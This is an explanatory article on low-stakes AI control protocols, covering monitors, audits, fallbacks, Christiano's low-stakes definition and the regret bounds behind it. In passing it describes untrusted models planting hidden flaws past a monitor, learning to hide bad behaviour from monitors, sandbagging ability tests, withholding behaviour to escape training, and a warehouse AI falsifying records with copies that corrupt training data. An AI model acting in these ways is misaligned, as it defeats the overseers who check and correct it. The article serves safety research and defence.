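# Low-stakes control protocols for AI systems: monitoring, fallback and correction when single errors do little harm

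## What is a control protocol, and what is it for?

A control protocol is a set of rules for using an AI model that has not been shown to behave well. The rules are meant to keep the work acceptably safe even if the model misbehaves. They cover what the model may do, who or what checks it, and what happens when a check fails. A low-stakes control protocol is for settings where a few bad decisions cannot do much harm. The field that studies these rules is called AI control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that over a hundred experts helped to prepare, still described the field as nascent.

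Engineers used the term "control" before AI researchers did. In engineering, it usually means regulating a running system, often through feedback, so that it does what its operators want despite disturbances, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a list of research priorities. In AI control, the model itself may be the source of the disturbance.

### Agents and misalignment

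Most of the models in question work as AI agents. An agent combines a general-purpose model, of the kind behind a chatbot, with software that gives it a memory, access to a computer and tools such as a web browser. A person states a goal in ordinary language, and the model plans, acts, checks the result and acts again. Bengio and colleagues regard agents as riskier than chatbots when they fail, because an agent may have changed files before anyone looks, while a chatbot's bad answer has no effect until somebody relies on it.

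A model is misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intended. This can happen unintentionally because developers do not write a model's behaviour by hand. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the model until its outputs score well, and developers cannot fully predict what other behaviour this produces.

Bengio and colleagues describe two ways for this to go wrong. In the first, the feedback is a poor measure of the real aim. In one experiment, AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them, but no more accurate. In the second, the feedback is correct but the model learns the wrong lesson from it. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

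Neither case involves anything like malice, and the usual definitions of misalignment do not require it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the approach of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, calls a system misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. The paper uses "knowingly" loosely enough to include a bias that the model has learned as a kind of instinct. It treats mistakes separately. For example, an agent that runs a power grid makes a mistake if it burns out a line without knowing that the line needed maintenance. Ordinary testing handles mistakes fairly well because nothing in the system is working against the tests, but a misaligned model may work against them.

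Experts disagree about how bad this could get. Some of those Bengio and colleagues survey think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the trouble in time. A developer can adopt a control protocol without taking a side, because the protocol only has to work if the model turns out badly.

### Why anyone would use such a model

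The cautious alternative is to leave a model switched off until somebody has shown that it is well-intentioned, but nobody knows how to show that. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there were no reliable methods for assessing how misaligned a model is. Testing has since become harder in one respect, because models can now often tell a test from real use, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute warns that this makes test results less trustworthy. Sheahan (2026) points out in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures appear only once a model is given the full range of real requests, however long it was tested in the laboratory beforehand.

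AI systems already do valuable work for their developers. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, developers first use their most capable models internally, without outside oversight. The institute says that in 2026 this use extends across whole organisations and includes building new models and automating safety checks.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which the company let some of its staff use a model trained for long-running tasks. The model's persistence helped it with difficult, open-ended problems but also gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. Staff saw failures that the company's existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. It then built new tests, improved the model's training, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and gave users more visibility and control before restoring limited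 access. The following month, the newsletter thezvi quoted the journalist Alex Heath as saying that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told him the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Control is therefore already a practical need, since a developer can have direct evidence that a model takes unwanted actions and still have good uses for it.

### The roles, and an example

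An *untrusted model* is a capable model that might misbehave on purpose, because nobody has shown that it won't. Shah and colleagues compare it to an untrusted insider in computer security, someone who already has access. A *trusted model* is one, usually weaker, that its developers judge unlikely to cause serious harm on purpose. A *monitor* scores another model's actions for signs of harm; it can be a model, a simple program or a person. The *fallback* is what happens instead when the monitor raises an alarm. An *audit* is a careful check of an action, often one picked at random and often after the fact.

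Suppose a software company has a thousand small programming jobs a week (the numbers here and below are invented). It could run them like this:

1. The strong, untrusted model writes a change to the code. It has no permission to put the change into the product.
2. A weaker, trusted model reads the job description and the change, and gives a score from 0 to 100 for how likely the change is to contain deliberate harm, such as a hidden way past the program's security.
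3. The thirty changes with the highest scores go to an engineer. The rest go into the product.
4. The engineer approves a flagged change or rejects it. After a rejection, the trusted model does the job instead, which is the fallback.
5. The engineer also picks ten of the unflagged changes at random and reads them closely. This audit gives the company some idea of what the monitor misses.

This arrangement is a way to allocate limited human attention. Shah and colleagues think people could usually recognise an unsafe output from the models of 2025 when they looked at it, and that the main difficulty was looking at enough of them. If a careful reading takes ten minutes, reading all thousand changes would take about 167 hours, or roughly a week's work for four full-time engineers. Reading forty takes less than seven hours. The engineer can also make mistakes. Bengio and colleagues note that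 people who supervise AI tend to trust it more than they should, and an engineer who has just read twenty-nine harmless changes may not read the thirtieth very closely.

OpenAI uses a similar system to monitor its internal coding agents, as Tarre reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). A monitor built on the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model reviews the agents' tool use and written reasoning, and passes suspicious cases to people. The main difference from the invented example is that OpenAI's monitor reviews a session after it has ended, so it can find harm and help to correct it but cannot stop the first instance.

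### What "trusted" rests on

Developers have two kinds of ground for calling a model trusted, its limited ability and its record in tests.

The argument from ability is roughly that, to do deliberate harm and keep it hidden, a model would have to understand its own situation, work out that concealment serves some goal, and act subtly enough that nobody notices. Shah and colleagues propose testing for each of these abilities separately. A model that clearly lacks them is unlikely to carry out a hidden plan, whatever tendencies it picked up in training, and the argument doesn't require a list of every possible way to do harm. It is helped by the fact that a monitor only outputs scores, so it has few ways to affect anything else. For evidence from the model's record, developers can look at how it behaved in earlier use. They can also plant a flaw in real code and see whether the model flags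 it.

None of this proves that the trusted model is aligned. The Singapore AI Safety Institute calls the unverified alignment of AI overseers a core research gap that grows as companies hand more of their safety work to AI. A test record covers only the situations that someone thought to test. A low score on an ability test is weaker evidence of low ability if the model might have underperformed on purpose, so Shah and colleagues recommend using several methods to draw out a model's abilities and comparing the results.

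The label "trusted" also applies only to a particular role, since a model that is safe as a scorer of code may not be safe as an agent with wide permissions. It describes a model's intent, not its skill. The limited ability that makes a monitor trustworthy also makes it worse at understanding clever code. This seems to be the biggest difficulty with the arrangement, and it probably gets worse with time. Shah and colleagues expected in 2025 that arguments that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do harm might soon stop applying to new models. If so, developers will have to choose their trusted models from older or smaller ones, and the gap in ability between the monitor and the model it watches will grow.

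### Safety against usefulness

Researchers judge a protocol by its usefulness, meaning how much good work comes out, and its safety, meaning how well it prevents harm. Shah and colleagues explain that researchers measure usefulness under ordinary conditions, and safety on the worst-case assumption that the untrusted model is misaligned. To estimate safety, a team of people plays the attacker, taking charge of the untrusted model and trying to get something harmful past the checks.

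The coding example has two obvious extremes. The company could give every job to the weak model, or it could use the strong one unchecked. Say that the strong model does 900 of the 1,000 jobs properly and the weak one 500. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the weak model redo every flagged job, without an engineer in between. If *f* is the share of jobs that the monitor flags, and flagged jobs are no harder or easier than the rest, the number of jobs done properly is

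(1 − *f*) × 900 + *f* × 500.

When *f* = 0, the result is that of the strong model unchecked, and when *f* = 1, it is that of the weak model alone. With thirty flags, *f* is 0.03 and the result is 888. If the strong model is well-behaved, all thirty flags are false alarms, and the company loses twelve jobs a week to them.

In the worst case, the strong model might deliberately plant a flaw in, say, twenty changes a week. With no checks, all twenty would go into the product. If fourteen of them were among the thirty changes that the monitor flags, six would get through. Using only the weak model would avoid these planted flaws altogether.

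| | Jobs done properly, if the strong model is well-behaved | Planted flaws that get through, if it is not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak model only | 500 | 0 |
| Strong model, thirty changes flagged | 888 | 6 |
| Strong model, unchecked | 900 | 20 |

On these numbers, the protocol stops 70% of the flaws in exchange for a little over 1% of the output. That seems a good trade if the remaining six flaws a week are tolerable, which depends entirely on what a flaw can do. The calculation also leaves out drawbacks that Shah and colleagues mention, including computing power, delay, privacy and complexity. They advise measuring the trade-off in conditions as close as possible to real use.

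Sometimes a developer doesn't have to trade usefulness for safety. For example, models that write out their reasoning before they answer tend to perform better, and the written reasoning makes them easier to oversee. More often, according to Shah and colleagues, progress means that a developer gives up less useful work for the same protection.

### How control differs from alignment training and misuse safeguards

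Alignment training tries to produce a model that pursues the goals its developers intended. Control limits the damage if that training has failed. Shah and colleagues want both, as two lines of defence. The difference is clearest in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use. A developer can argue that the model could not do serious harm if it tried. In a control argument, the developer accepts that it could, but argues that people would notice and correct the harmful output in time. In an alignment argument, as Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) define it in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, the developer argues that the model is able to take such actions but will not.

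Developers have a practical reason to keep the two lines somewhat apart. If they train a model on its monitor's scores, the model may learn to hide bad behaviour from the monitor instead of stopping it. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest that developers may want to keep the monitor out of training, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute also warns that using a monitor in training can make it less reliable.

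Misuse safeguards, by contrast, protect against users with bad intent, such as a hacker who wants help attacking a power station. The developer vets users, filters requests, guards the model against theft and trains it to refuse harmful requests. Filtering requests would do little in the coding example, where the company has asked for nothing improper.

The two aims can conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think alignment need not do so in principle. A model that faithfully does what people want can also do what malicious people want. They count control methods among the remedies. This makes sense for a monitor that checks only actions, because a hidden way past a program's security is harmful whether the idea came from the model, its user, or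 a malicious instruction the model picked up on a website.

The line between control and alignment is not sharp either. Buhl and colleagues, several of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, sketch a safety case in which a model learns honesty through debate and keeps training while in use. They call it debatable whether this is control, alignment or a combination. The argument relies mainly on training, as alignment arguments do. But they accept that some of the model's outputs will be misaligned, and the argument holds only where a few errors are tolerable. Control and alignment combine naturally in low-stakes settings because people who can correct errors afterwards can also retrain the model on what a careful audit has found. A rule that tells them to do so is part of both the control protocol and the model's training.

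## When is a setting low-stakes?

In the coding example, six planted flaws a week got past the monitor. If the program books meeting rooms, the worst flaw wastes an afternoon for some people, but if it moves customers' money, one flaw could empty many accounts before anyone notices. The model and the checks are the same in both cases, so the difference in stakes comes from the setting.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed the usual definition in 2021. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions. They care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. If the AI starts to behave badly, further training changes its behaviour before it has done anything irreversible.

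A low-stakes setting requires more than modest permissions for the AI. The AI must also be unable to corrupt its own training quickly or to seize resources from people, because either would prevent people from correcting its errors. Christiano meant this condition to cover all the AI systems in the world together.

He wanted the definition for his research on finding a training objective that rewards what people actually want. He hoped to set aside the problem of models that learn the wrong lesson from correct feedback, like the agent that ignored the coin after it was moved. In a low-stakes setting, developers can train the model on the decisions that come up in practice, and its mistakes in the meantime do little harm. The definition is also useful for control, because it separates settings where correcting errors afterwards is enough from those where it isn't.

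### The definition in symbols

An AI system receives a sequence of inputs x[1], x[2], … x[T] and produces outputs y[1], y[2], … y[T], where T is the total number of decisions. For an AI that handles customer complaints, x[t] could be complaint number t and y[t] the AI's response to it. The definition needs three more symbols:

- U[t](y) is the expected value of everything that follows if the AI outputs y at step t and then behaves well at every later step.
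- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is a bound on the difference that one decision can make. For any two outputs y and y′ that the AI could give at the same step, U[t](y) − U[t](y′) is never more than ρ.
- k is the latency. Developers have time to train the AI on everything up to step t before it makes decision t + k.

Assuming good behaviour at every later step isolates the effect of a single output. Suppose the AI wrongly suspends a customer's account. A well-behaved AI would restore it at the next opportunity, so the loss is a short inconvenience. If the AI instead deletes the only copy of the customer's records, later good behaviour cannot restore them, and U[t] falls by their full value. Irreversible harm therefore makes ρ large, so the definition needs no separate symbol for it.

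Regret is the total value lost compared with what an aligned model would have achieved. The target is to keep it within O(ρk√T), meaning at most some constant times ρk√T. Christiano argued that online training, which continues while the model is in use, should be able to meet this target if the training objective is perfect.

Because the permitted loss grows with the square root of T, four times as many decisions only double it. The permitted loss per decision therefore shrinks the longer the AI runs.

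The product ρk is the most damage the AI can do before its training catches up with its behaviour. If ρk is as large as the total value at stake, an AI could destroy all of that value and still meet the target. Christiano therefore called the bound meaningful only when ρk is small compared with the total.

### A worked example

Suppose the worst possible decision is $100 worse than the best one, and the AI makes 50 decisions before it can learn from an earlier one. Then ρk is $5,000. Ignoring the constant, the bound over a million decisions is $5,000 × 1,000, or $5 million. An AI that made the worst possible decision every time would lose $100 million, so the bound is 5% of that. Over ten thousand decisions, the bound is $500,000 out of a possible $1 million, or half.

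| Decisions (T) | Latency (k) | Bound on the loss | Total at stake | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 50 | $500,000 | $1 million | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | $5 million | $100 million | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | $50 million | $100 million | 50% |
| 25,000,000 | 50 | $25 million | $2.5 billion | 1% |

When each of T decisions has the same amount ρ at stake, the total at stake is ρT. With a latency of k, the bound is ρk√T, so its share of the total is ρk√T / ρT = k/√T. This share depends on the latency and the number of decisions, but not on the dollar value of each decision. With a latency of 50, the bound exceeds the total for any run shorter than 2,500 decisions, so it guarantees nothing.

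Real decisions differ in size, and ρ has to cover the worst case. Suppose one decision in ten thousand has $100,000 at stake. Then ρ rises to $100,000, and the bound over a million decisions becomes $5 billion, although the total at stake is only about $110 million. The hundred large decisions have made the guarantee worthless for the other 999,900. The company can restore it by taking those hundred away from the AI, for example by having a person approve every payment above $100. Deployments often mix high-stakes and low-stakes decisions, and a company can run the low-stakes part under looser rules if it can reliably separate out the rest.

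The bound also assumes that the trained model stops making mistakes. Buhl and colleagues add a term for a model that still errs in a share ε′ of cases after successful training, which makes the regret O(ρk√T + ρε′T). If ε′ is 1%, the new term adds $1 million over the million $100 decisions. This term grows in proportion to T, so its average per decision doesn't fall with longer use. Beyond 25 million decisions, it is larger than the first term.

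Dollars are a poor measure of some harms, and Buhl and colleagues also offer a version that only counts actions. Z is the smallest number of individually bad actions that would cause an unacceptable outcome. If an AI takes 2,000 actions in a run and 0.5% of them are bad, the expected number of bad actions is ten. The setting is clearly not low-stakes if Z is 3. If Z is 100, there is a wide margin, as long as errors from separate runs can't combine. They pessimistically assume that the AI uses each error as harmfully as a competent adversary would, so the error rate limits how many bad actions the AI can take, but it may take them wherever they do the most damage.

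### Low stakes and low risk

Low stakes are easy to confuse with low risk. Definitions of risk usually combine how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, as the European Union's AI Act does in *Article 3* (European Commission). *Risk levels*, a guide to the act by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives spam filters, product suggestions, customer service chatbots and computer games as examples of AI that poses no particular risk. Most of these are probably low-stakes too, since a single error, such as a misfiled email, rarely matters.

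Two AIs can have the same expected loss even though only one works in a low-stakes setting. For example, one AI might make a million decisions a year, each with a one-in-ten chance of wasting $10, for an expected loss of $1 million. Another might run a chemical plant and have a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a $1 billion accident, which is also an expected loss of $1 million. The first setting is low-stakes because the company will see about 100,000 small errors a year and can train the AI on them. The plant's owner will probably see no accident at all, and if one happens, correction comes too late.

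Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, similarly found the common formula of probability times consequence misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They proposed instead to describe a risk by a list of scenarios, each with its probability and damage. From this list, an analyst can draw a curve that shows the probability of suffering at least a given level of damage. Stakes in Christiano's sense depend mostly on the greatest possible damage, where the curve ends, and much less on the probabilities along the curve.

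Christiano's formal version makes the separation imperfectly. The bound ρ compares the best and worst outputs that the AI *could* give, so a developer can't lower it by arguing that the model would probably never choose the worst one. That suits control, where nobody has established what the model will choose. But U[t] is an expected value, so it still averages over chance events in the outside world. An output with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 billion loss counts as a loss of only $1,000. A setting full of such outputs could pass the formal test even though most people would call it high-stakes.

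Small chances like these add up. If each of a million decisions carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each decision, whereas standard theory sums gains and losses. They want the total chance of catastrophe to approach zero as the number of decisions grows. The usual goal is for the average loss per decision to approach zero, which an AI can achieve despite a few ruinous mistakes. An operator worried about rare disasters should probably set a separate limit on the worst single outcome rather than rely on ρ alone.

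Catastrophe here means any harm that nobody can repair, however local. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which can't make up for a crash by driving very well afterwards. The paper illustrates the general difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which an agent must choose between two actions. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the agent can't tell which is which without trying one.

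Some theorists avoid this problem by judging an agent only on how well it does from its current state. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in Hell then counts as a success, because nothing it does there makes any difference. Christiano's measure of regret instead compares the AI with a model that was aligned from the start, so a decision is charged with all the future value it loses.

The difference affects what evidence a developer needs. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a 2026 paper, warns that a system can score excellently on average while hiding a handful of extreme errors, and recommends actively searching for failures that occur once in a thousand cases or less. This is good advice for the chemical plant. In a setting that really is low-stakes, no single error is extreme, so a good average cannot hide a disastrous one. But if someone has wrongly classified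 the setting as low-stakes, a good average is very weak evidence of safety.

A setting can fall below legal thresholds for catastrophe and still be high-stakes. California's law on large AI developers, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers catastrophic risks in which a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. An error by an AI that sets drug doses for one hospital patient at a time would fall far below that threshold, but the setting would still be high-stakes because one wrong dose can kill.

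### Questions to ask of a real deployment

Few operators will be able to calculate ρ, but they can estimate what goes into it. They can start with the worst thing the AI could do in one action. That depends on what its permissions allow, which may be far worse than anything it normally does. An AI that usually issues $15 refunds but has access to the company's whole bank account has a very large ρ. A $100 limit in the payment software makes ρ much smaller, however the model behaves.

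Operators should then ask how much of the harm they could undo, and how easily. For example, they can restore a deleted file from a backup but can't undo the disclosure of a private message to a stranger. In its guidance on AI agents, the Singapore regulator IMDA lists reversibility, the scope of an agent's actions and its level of autonomy as factors, and suggests that organisations limit the scope early. A summary of the guidance on the legal site Mondaq also lists the tolerance for error in the field where the agent works, the agent's access to sensitive data and the complexity of its task. All of these factors mainly affect how much harm an action could do. Christiano's latency also reflects how many actions the AI takes before anyone corrects it.

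That number depends on how soon people notice an error and how soon they retrain the model. A company that retrains every night but discovers bad refunds only at the end of the quarter has a latency of about three months' decisions. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described an AI that manages a warehouse. Delivery results go back to a data centre, but developers may not use them for training until months later. Switching the AI off, or handing its work to a fallback, can stop the losses sooner than retraining, but only once somebody has noticed them.

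The number of copies matters because k counts decisions, not days. Take an AI that handles 240 complaints a day, with at most $100 at stake in each, and suppose a correction takes one day. Then k is 240 and ρk is $24,000. With forty copies, k is 9,600 and ρk is $960,000. If the correction takes a week instead, ρk is $6.7 million. The stakes of each decision are the same as before, but a small shop that could survive losing $24,000 could be bankrupted by the larger loss.

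Copies of a model also tend to share its faults, so their errors may happen all at once. On AXRP, Christiano described a more worrying version, in which the warehouse AI cares about its recorded results and not about the deliveries. It falsifies the records once, people find out, and the incident becomes a training example. The AI might learn from this to stop falsifying records, or to falsify them so thoroughly that the truth never reaches the data centre. Christiano thought that if many AIs learned the second lesson and acted together, they could permanently corrupt the data that people rely on to correct them. An operator therefore has to consider what all the copies could do together, including to the records and the training system.

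Good answers to some of these questions don't always make up for a bad answer to another. For example, fast correction doesn't help if the first action can do unacceptable harm. Buhl and colleagues think the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not be in low-stakes settings, though earlier systems under careful conditions might be. Even in a low-stakes setting, many small harms can add up to a bad outcome.

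### Is this a clean subproblem?

Researchers have disagreed about how useful the definition is. Christiano thought it splits the alignment problem roughly into low-stakes decisions and the handling of catastrophes. He found this cleaner than the more common division into "outer alignment" (finding a good objective) and "inner alignment" (getting a model to pursue it robustly). He thought those labels were too vague for anyone to tell whether a proposed solution had succeeded.

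Rohin Shah, who was later lead author on DeepMind's paper about its approach to safety, discussed the idea with him in 2021 while preparing a newsletter summary. Shah liked the low-stakes assumption as a way to set aside distributional shift, the difference between the situations a model is trained on and those it encounters later, but he doubted that the assumption was especially clean. He suggested that researchers could get a similarly clean problem by assuming that the AI is trying to optimise the true reward function, a score that captures what people actually want.

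Christiano replied that he didn't know what this alternative meant. Developers give a model scores on a limited set of examples. Several reasonable rules may fit all the scores and still disagree about a new situation, so the scores don't determine which rule is the true one. Shah said he had imagined a function that assigns a score to every possible state of the environment, which leaves only one answer. Christiano then wondered what form such states would take and how anyone would write down a function of them.

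Shah also pointed out that the low-stakes assumption removes many difficulties, such as an AI that takes over its own training or changes its own reward. Christiano agreed but thought it important that there may be real settings where the assumption is true because people have protected the reward from tampering.

Shah and Christiano eventually agreed because of an observation Shah had made. The low-stakes assumption is about the environment, which is given to the researcher as part of the problem, while the alternative is about the AI, which the researcher is supposed to produce. Christiano thought this might be the main reason he liked his version, since it makes the assumption hard to exploit unfairly. If researchers may assume that an AI always finds the best strategy for its reward, they can propose training methods that would need an impossible amount of computation, and the assumption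 hides the flaw. Under the low-stakes assumption, a method that gives the AI a new way to do great harm violates the assumption, so its inventor has to deal with the problem. Christiano admitted that this protection is incomplete, since U[t] depends partly on how people train the AI.

Shah revised his published opinion to include this argument. He still had a reason of his own for liking the assumption: developers don't need a perfect reward function in advance, only one that is good enough on the examples the AI actually trains on. Another participant in the discussion thought this left more of the original problem unsolved than it seemed to. The AI can adapt safely to each new kind of decision only if the people or programs that score its decisions already judge that kind correctly.

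An assumption about the environment also has the advantage that outsiders can check it. An inspector can look at a payment limit, a list of permissions or a backup schedule, but has no comparable way to confirm that a model is aligned. The stakes still depend partly on the model, however. Buhl and colleagues warn that a system that keeps training while in use may become more capable, and may then need fewer bad actions to do the same harm. An operator who updates the model should therefore estimate the stakes again, even if its permissions have not changed.

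## Why can low-stakes settings use different protocols from high-stakes ones?

Suppose one AI decides a million refund claims a year, each worth up to $100, and another sets drug doses for a million hospital patients. Both get 0.1% of their decisions badly wrong. The first AI makes 1,000 errors, which cost its company at most $100,000. The second may kill 1,000 people. The same error rate is therefore acceptable for the refunds but not for the drug doses.

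A company that uses an AI to handle refunds needs an average-case guarantee, which limits the average loss per decision over a long run. It can let the AI pay refunds immediately, audit a random sample the next day, correct the errors it finds and retrain the AI on them. A hospital that uses an AI to choose doses needs a worst-case guarantee, which covers every decision, so a person or a program has to check each dose before the patient receives it and stop the dangerous ones.

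Checking every decision beforehand takes much more time than auditing a sample afterward. At one minute each, a million checks take about 16,700 hours, or a year's work for about eight people. Three thousand audits at ten minutes each take 500 hours. Advance checks also delay every decision, including the good ones.

The cheaper low-stakes protocol is safe only if retraining reduces losses and the company can tell from a sample of audits how many errors remain.

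### How retraining limits the total loss

Online learning is the study of algorithms that must act while still learning. *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) describes it as a repeated game. In round t, the learner chooses its settings w[t], a list of numbers. It then suffers a loss ℓ[t](w[t]), finds out how the loss would change if those numbers changed slightly, and adjusts the settings. The theory assumes nothing about where the losses come from, so an adversary may choose each one to hurt the learner.

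Regret here is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of some fixed settings u, which can be the best ones in hindsight. The proof needs three assumptions:

- Each loss is convex, which means roughly that its graph is bowl-shaped. A straight line that touches the graph at any point never rises above it.
- No two allowed settings are further apart than a distance D.
- The slope of the loss, which mathematicians call the gradient and write g[t], is never steeper than G.

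The algorithm is online gradient descent. After each round, it moves the settings a small step downhill, to w[t] − ηg[t], where η is the step size. If this lands outside the allowed settings, the algorithm moves to the nearest allowed point. The proof tracks the distance between the learner's settings and u.

1. Moving to the nearest allowed point never increases the distance to u, because u is itself allowed. Multiplying out the square therefore gives
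 |w[t+1] − u|² ≤ |w[t] − u|² − 2η g[t]·(w[t] − u) + η²|g[t]|².

2. Because the loss is convex, the straight line through the current point lies below the graph, and so
 ℓ[t](w[t]) − ℓ[t](u) ≤ g[t]·(w[t] − u).

3. Combining these two lines, and using G as the limit on the slope, gives the most that the learner can lose relative to u in one round:
 ℓ[t](w[t]) − ℓ[t](u) ≤ (|w[t] − u|² − |w[t+1] − u|²)/(2η) + ηG²/2.

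4. When we add up all T rounds, each distance appears once with a plus and once with a minus, except the first and the last. The first is at most D², and the last only lowers the sum. This leaves
 regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

5. Small steps make the first term large and big steps make the second term large. The best compromise is η = D/(G√T), which makes each term equal to DG√T/2. The result is
 regret ≤ DG√T.

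This works because whenever the learner does clearly worse than u, the correction moves it closer to u. The learner starts at most a distance D from u, so it can't keep doing clearly worse for long.

By the second step, no single round can cost the learner more than DG extra. DG therefore corresponds to ρ, the most that one decision can cost, and the bound matches Christiano's target of ρk√T for a latency of one decision. If DG is $100, the bound is $10,000 over ten thousand decisions, an average of $1 per decision. Over a million decisions, it is $100,000, an average of 10 cents. The bound holds for every sequence of losses, even one chosen by an adversary, but it limits only the total, so any single round may still cost the full $100.

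The best step size depends on T, which a company may not know in advance. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), another textbook, gives a version with steps that shrink over time and don't depend on T. Its regret is at most 1.5 times as large. Orabona also proves that no algorithm can improve on DG√T by more than a constant factor.

The small steps matter because refitting the AI each time to whatever would have worked best on all past cases can fail. Orabona gives an example in which the learner picks a number between −1 and 1, and its loss is that number times a multiplier. The multiplier is −0.5 in the first round and then alternates between 1 and −1. From the second round on, the best number for the past is always the worst for the next round, so a learner that refits this way loses 1 each time. Always picking 0 would lose nothing.

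To apply the bound to AI, Christiano defined the loss on each decision as how much worse the AI's output is than an aligned model's, assuming good behaviour follows in both cases. These losses add up to the AI's total loss. If a run starts with an aligned model making every decision, and the decisions are then handed over to the AI one at a time from first to last, each handover lowers the value of the run by the loss on that decision.

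### Late and partial feedback

The proof assumes that the learner receives each loss before its next decision. In practice, a customer may take weeks to complain about a wrong refund. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) describes a simple way to handle this delay, building on earlier work by Weinberger and Ordentlich. If feedback arrives d decisions late, the company can run d + 1 copies of the learner in rotation, so that each copy has the feedback on its last decision before it makes its next one.

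Each copy makes T/(d + 1) decisions and has regret of at most DG√(T/(d + 1)), so the d + 1 copies together have regret of at most DG√(T(d + 1)). If delays vary, the company starts a new copy whenever all the others are waiting.

*A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) gives √(T(d + 1)) as the best possible regret rate for a fixed delay d. A latency of k corresponds to a delay of k − 1, so regret grows like √(kT). This is less than Christiano's k√T, so his target is lenient, at least for convex losses. With $100 at stake per decision, a latency of 50 and a million decisions, the bound falls from $5 million to about $707,000, ignoring constants.

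Delayed feedback does less harm in a stable setting. Joulani and colleagues found that delay multiplies regret when an adversary chooses the cases, but only adds to it when the cases come independently from a fixed source. This makes sense because late feedback is still correct if nothing has changed.

A few very slow cases needn't weaken the guarantee much either. Suppose that in a million decisions the company judges all but 1,000 immediately, and those 1,000 each wait for 100,000 further decisions. The total delay is 100 million, and the part of the bound that comes from delay is proportional to its square root, 10,000. Ryabchenko and colleagues include a method that reduces this part to about 1,000 by skipping exceptionally slow feedback.

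The guarantee also depends on what the feedback contains. The proof assumes that the learner finds out how its loss would have changed with different settings, but a company often knows only how the AI's action turned out. For that kind of feedback, Ryabchenko and colleagues prove a bound that grows like T^(3/4) times the square root of the number of settings. For a million decisions, T^(3/4) is about 31,600, whereas √T is 1,000. Having a billion settings multiplies the bound by another 31,600, so it exceeds the total at stake until the model has made about 10¹⁸ decisions. The AI can learn much more from auditors who record what it should have done than from auditors who only mark its action as good or bad.

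A company that audits only a sample of decisions can train only on that sample. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues calculate how much this can increase a learner's regret. They take a learner designed for feedback on every decision and show it the right action only in randomly chosen cases. If its regret over m decisions with complete feedback is R(m), then its regret over T decisions with an average of m audits is at most (T/m) × R(m). When R(m) is √m, this bound is T/√m, or 1/√m per decision, where the worst possible error counts as 1.

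With 10,000 audits, the bound on the average loss is therefore 1% of the worst possible error, whether the audits come from a hundred thousand decisions or a million. A company can double the AI's workload without doubling its audits and keep the same bound. The company has to choose the audits at random, because the proof relies on the audited cases being typical of the rest.

### Why the proof doesn't cover neural networks

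The models are neural networks, whose losses aren't convex. The graph of the loss has many valleys, so a step downhill may lead away from the best settings. The second step of the proof then fails, and nothing else in the proof limits the regret.

In *low stakes alignment*, the 2021 post that introduced the definition, Christiano accepted that one usually can't prove much of interest about gradient descent on neural networks. He still thought it reasonable to expect a similar bound if gradient descent can easily find the aligned model used for comparison. All the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with the theory, and he was prepared to change his mind if new ones weren't.

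Another reason, from Shah's summary of the post (which Christiano called accurate), is that when gradient descent falls short of the best settings, it will probably do so about equally for aligned and unaligned models. The AI may then do its job less well than it could, but this doesn't make it any less aligned than the model it is compared with.

However, some later evidence shows that networks trained continually on changing data can gradually lose their ability to learn, which researchers call a loss of plasticity. *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2024) describes two kinds of remedy. One resets the parts of the network that have stopped being useful, and the other pulls the network's weights back towards their starting values or towards fresh random ones. A company that plans to retrain the same model for years therefore can't assume that later rounds of training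 will work as well as the first.

Without convexity, theorists can still prove something weaker. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) studies the condition that the average gradient approaches zero, which ordinary gradient descent with constant steps can achieve. For an AI that estimates how much customers are owed, this can mean that its errors average zero. But they would also average zero if the AI overpaid half the customers by $20 and underpaid the other half by $20. The condition neither implies low regret nor follows from it.

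Training can only reinforce behaviour that a model tries, so an untrusted model could hold back well-rewarded behaviour to keep training from reinforcing it. Buhl and colleagues therefore also require evidence that the model isn't doing this, and they say that nobody yet knows how to get such evidence reliably.

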